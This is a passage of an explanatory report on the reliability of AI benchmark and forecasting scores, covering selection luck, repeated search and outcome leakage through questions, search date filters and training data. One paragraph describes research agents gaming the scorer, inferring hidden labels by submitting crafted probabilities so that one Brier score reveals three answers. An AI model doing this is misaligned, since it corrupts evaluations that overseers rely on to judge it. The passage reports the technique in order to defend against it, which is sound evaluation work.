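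Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 real benchmarks, which measure success at tasks rather than Brier loss. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the model that scored highest on it, and measured how much that score exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the difference to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 systems were tied at 79.2%, and luck had raised that score by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

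The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues selected winners on half the tasks and re-scored them on the other half. The average overstatement was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The method corrects only for luck in the sample of tasks, not for leaked questions or for developers who adapt their systems to the test.

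### Repeated search

AI research agents can try far more versions than a human team, but the apparent improvement from luck alone grows slowly with the number of attempts. In the running example, the best of 1,000 equally good models would look 0.031 better than it is, and the best of 10,000 would look 0.037 better.

An agent that learns from each score can do much more damage. The agents in an earlier experiment inferred hidden labels by changing one answer at a time, and an exact Brier score would let them work faster. A report of 50% adds 0.25 to the total loss whether or not the event happens. An agent could report 50% on every question except three, and report 25%, 37.5% and 43.75% on those. If they happen, these three events raise the total loss by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively. All eight combinations of outcomes give different totals, so one score reveals three labels. The Brier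 score is strictly proper, but the agent is using it to obtain information rather than to get the best expected score.

Rounding the reported losses helps, as does limiting the number of submissions. On 500 questions, the eight average losses differ by less than 0.002, so a service that reported only two decimal places would usually hide the differences.

The standard safeguard is a held-out test that is not used in the search. If the developer picks one model first and scores it once on new questions, selection does not bias the score. But the test becomes less reliable as people reuse it to choose between models. If a developer scores five equally good finalists on a held-out test of 500 questions and keeps the best, half of the original effect returns, about 0.011.

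### Leaked outcomes in forecasting tests

A held-out test also fails if the models have already had access to the answers. This is a particular risk in backtesting, where a developer asks a model to forecast events that have already happened. Even if the outcomes are recorded correctly and the scoring rule is proper, the model may score well by reproducing results from its training data.

Even the choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 test made up of resolved questions, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that a model could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another this way. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer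 could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw. They can reveal their own answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. Few people would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. After training, a small language model from 2021 answered up to 80% of one such set of four-option questions correctly without being given any documents, compared with 25% for guessing.

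Search tools also leak outcomes. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*) searched for pages dated before each of 393 resolved questions opened. Google's date filter let through at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did for 55%. One page about missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept updating it until 2023. Another was an old article with a recent headline in the sidebar.

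They then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned such a page. A model's Brier loss was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer itself. The average effect over a full set of questions would be smaller, because many questions have no such page. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) dated the individual claims in models' explanations and also found substantial leakage, both with ordinary prompts and with unfiltered search.

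Even without search, a model can still have learned outcomes in training. Developers usually check for this leakage by comparing the model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's training data ended, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its data ends than about later ones. They prove that no test using only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish this advantage from leakage.

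Even a faint memory of the outcome distorts a score. If a leak moves a forecast halfway from the honest report to the outcome, the error halves and the Brier loss falls by three quarters. For an event that happens, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie tested the effect by training two copies of a model on documents that differed only in whether they stated the outcomes. Training on one document per question that stated the outcome lowered the Brier loss by about 0.01, and training on 64 lowered it by 0.063.

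With better comparisons, such as a similar model whose training data ended earlier, the suspicious gaps in five models were no longer significant. But one test found a sudden change of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's score at the date its training data ends, which is evidence of leakage. The other results do not prove that those models are free of leakage, because the comparisons could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 or more, which are larger than the 0.022 that luck gives the best of 50 models. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that when candidates have different biases, choosing the highest score also selects for bias, so a leaky test favours the models with the most leaked information.

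Asking about events that have not happened yet removes the risk of leaked outcomes, but the outcomes may not be known for months or years. A developer in a hurry will have fewer resolved questions, so luck matters more. With 100 resolved questions instead of 500, the best of the 50 equally good models would look about 0.049 better than it is.
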